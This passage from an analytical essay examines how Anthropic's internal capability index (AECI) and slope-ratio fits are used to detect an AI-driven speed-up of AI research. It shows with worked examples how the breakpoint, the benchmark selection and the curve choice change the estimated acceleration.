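These units are important to Anthropic's safety policy because one of its thresholds is a dramatic speed-up of AI research caused by AI, to roughly two years of progress in one. Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Mythos Preview to look for such a speed-up. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

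For each of its models that set a new high score, Anthropic plots the score against the model's release date. It chooses a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the points before it and another to the points after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview served as the breakpoint.

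The slope ratio doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how large its unit is. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic at first set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. Correcting that changes the scores but not the ratio, because shifting the scale or stretching it evenly affects both slopes equally. The ratio would change only if some parts of the scale stretched more than others, as they would with a different curve.

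The system card acknowledges that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely and that the trend rests on a small number of models. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The size of the bend also varied a lot when Anthropic changed the data and the method.

A single jump would also produce a wide range of ratios. Suppose scores rise steadily by 3 points a quarter, then one model scores 6 points above the line. The gain over one quarter is 9 points, or three times the usual rate. Over two quarters it is 12 points, or twice the usual rate, and over three quarters it is 15 points, or about 1.7 times. A user would need scores from later models to tell whether the slope itself has changed.

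Even a lasting change wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, but it published few details. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, yet Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than double, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power. The AECI is better for ruling out a speed-up than for explaining one, because if capabilities in general weren't improving faster, Anthropic could be fairly sure that AI wasn't speeding them up.

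In July, Anthropic called the evidence from later models inconclusive. By September, it thought that Mythos Preview had moved the whole trend line up once, without making it steeper. The scores had also changed, because Anthropic refits the whole scale for each system card. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July and 160.7 in September, when Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. Comparing the July score for Opus 5 with the September score for Mythos 5.1 would reverse their order in the September scores, though that order is uncertain because their intervals overlap so much.

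METR reached a different conclusion in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices in the analysis, and was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was very uncertain about this.

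A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. That is a judgement from a chart, but it shows how hard it is to tell a jump from a steeper slope with so few models.

### What survives a different curve

Defenders of capability scales can reply that the exact units don't matter for many purposes, because any reasonable curve should keep the models in the same order and show a large change in the trend.

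On a single benchmark, the shape of the curve relating capability to score doesn't change how models rank, since a higher score means a higher capability on any rising curve. With several benchmarks, the curve affects how much a gain on an easy test counts relative to a gain on a hard one. Two models with different strengths could swap ranks depending on the curve, but a model that is better on every benchmark would stay ahead.

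To test the claim about trends, take one benchmark and four models released at equal intervals, which score 12%, 27%, 50% and 88%. Here are the gains in capability on three S-shaped curves:

| Curve | Average gain in each of the first two intervals | Gain in the last interval | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| 1 − exp(−eˣ), which approaches 100% quickly | 0.85 | 1.12 | 1.3 |
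| exp(−e⁻ˣ), which approaches 100% slowly | 0.56 | 1.69 | 3.0 |

All three curves show an acceleration, but its size ranges from 1.3 to 3. A smaller acceleration may not appear on every curve. If the last model had scored 78% instead of 88%, progress would have sped up by about 27% on the logistic curve and slowed down by about 8% on the second one.

An index with many overlapping benchmarks should be less sensitive to the choice of curve than this, and its data can rule out curves that fit badly. But Mythos Preview's capability was above the difficulty of most benchmarks in the AECI, so there was little data to rule out curves at that level. A conclusion that depends on a threshold of exactly two is especially sensitive to this choice, because a reasonable change of curve could move the result across the threshold.

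There is some evidence that the acceleration is more than a flaw in the scale. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 also appears in the public ECI, so the company's internal benchmarks can't be the only cause. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't. nostalgebraist suggests that the same change in training may have caused Anthropic's speed-up later.

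Comparing developers also provides a check on the units. If one part of the scale were stretched, so that the same improvement earned more points there, each developer's models should seem to speed up as they passed through it. Anthropic's models had reached 139 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well before their speed-up, while OpenAI's sped up when the best models scored lower. A single stretched region can't easily explain both. A change in the tests' subjects still could, if new tests happened to suit OpenAI's models first and Anthropic's later.

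Some comparisons don't need equal units. If today's best open model matches the best closed model of eight months ago, it is eight months behind on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. Units do matter when a model is ahead of the trend. Saying that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead on the cyber index requires extending the trend line beyond the earlier models, and where that line goes depends on the units.

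A forecaster who wants to claim that progress has doubled should fix the set of benchmarks in advance, include subjects that developers haven't concentrated on, and fit several curves. If the ratio stays well above 1 for every curve, progress has very probably sped up on those benchmarks. To say that it has doubled, the forecaster would need ratios close to 2 for every curve that fits the data.
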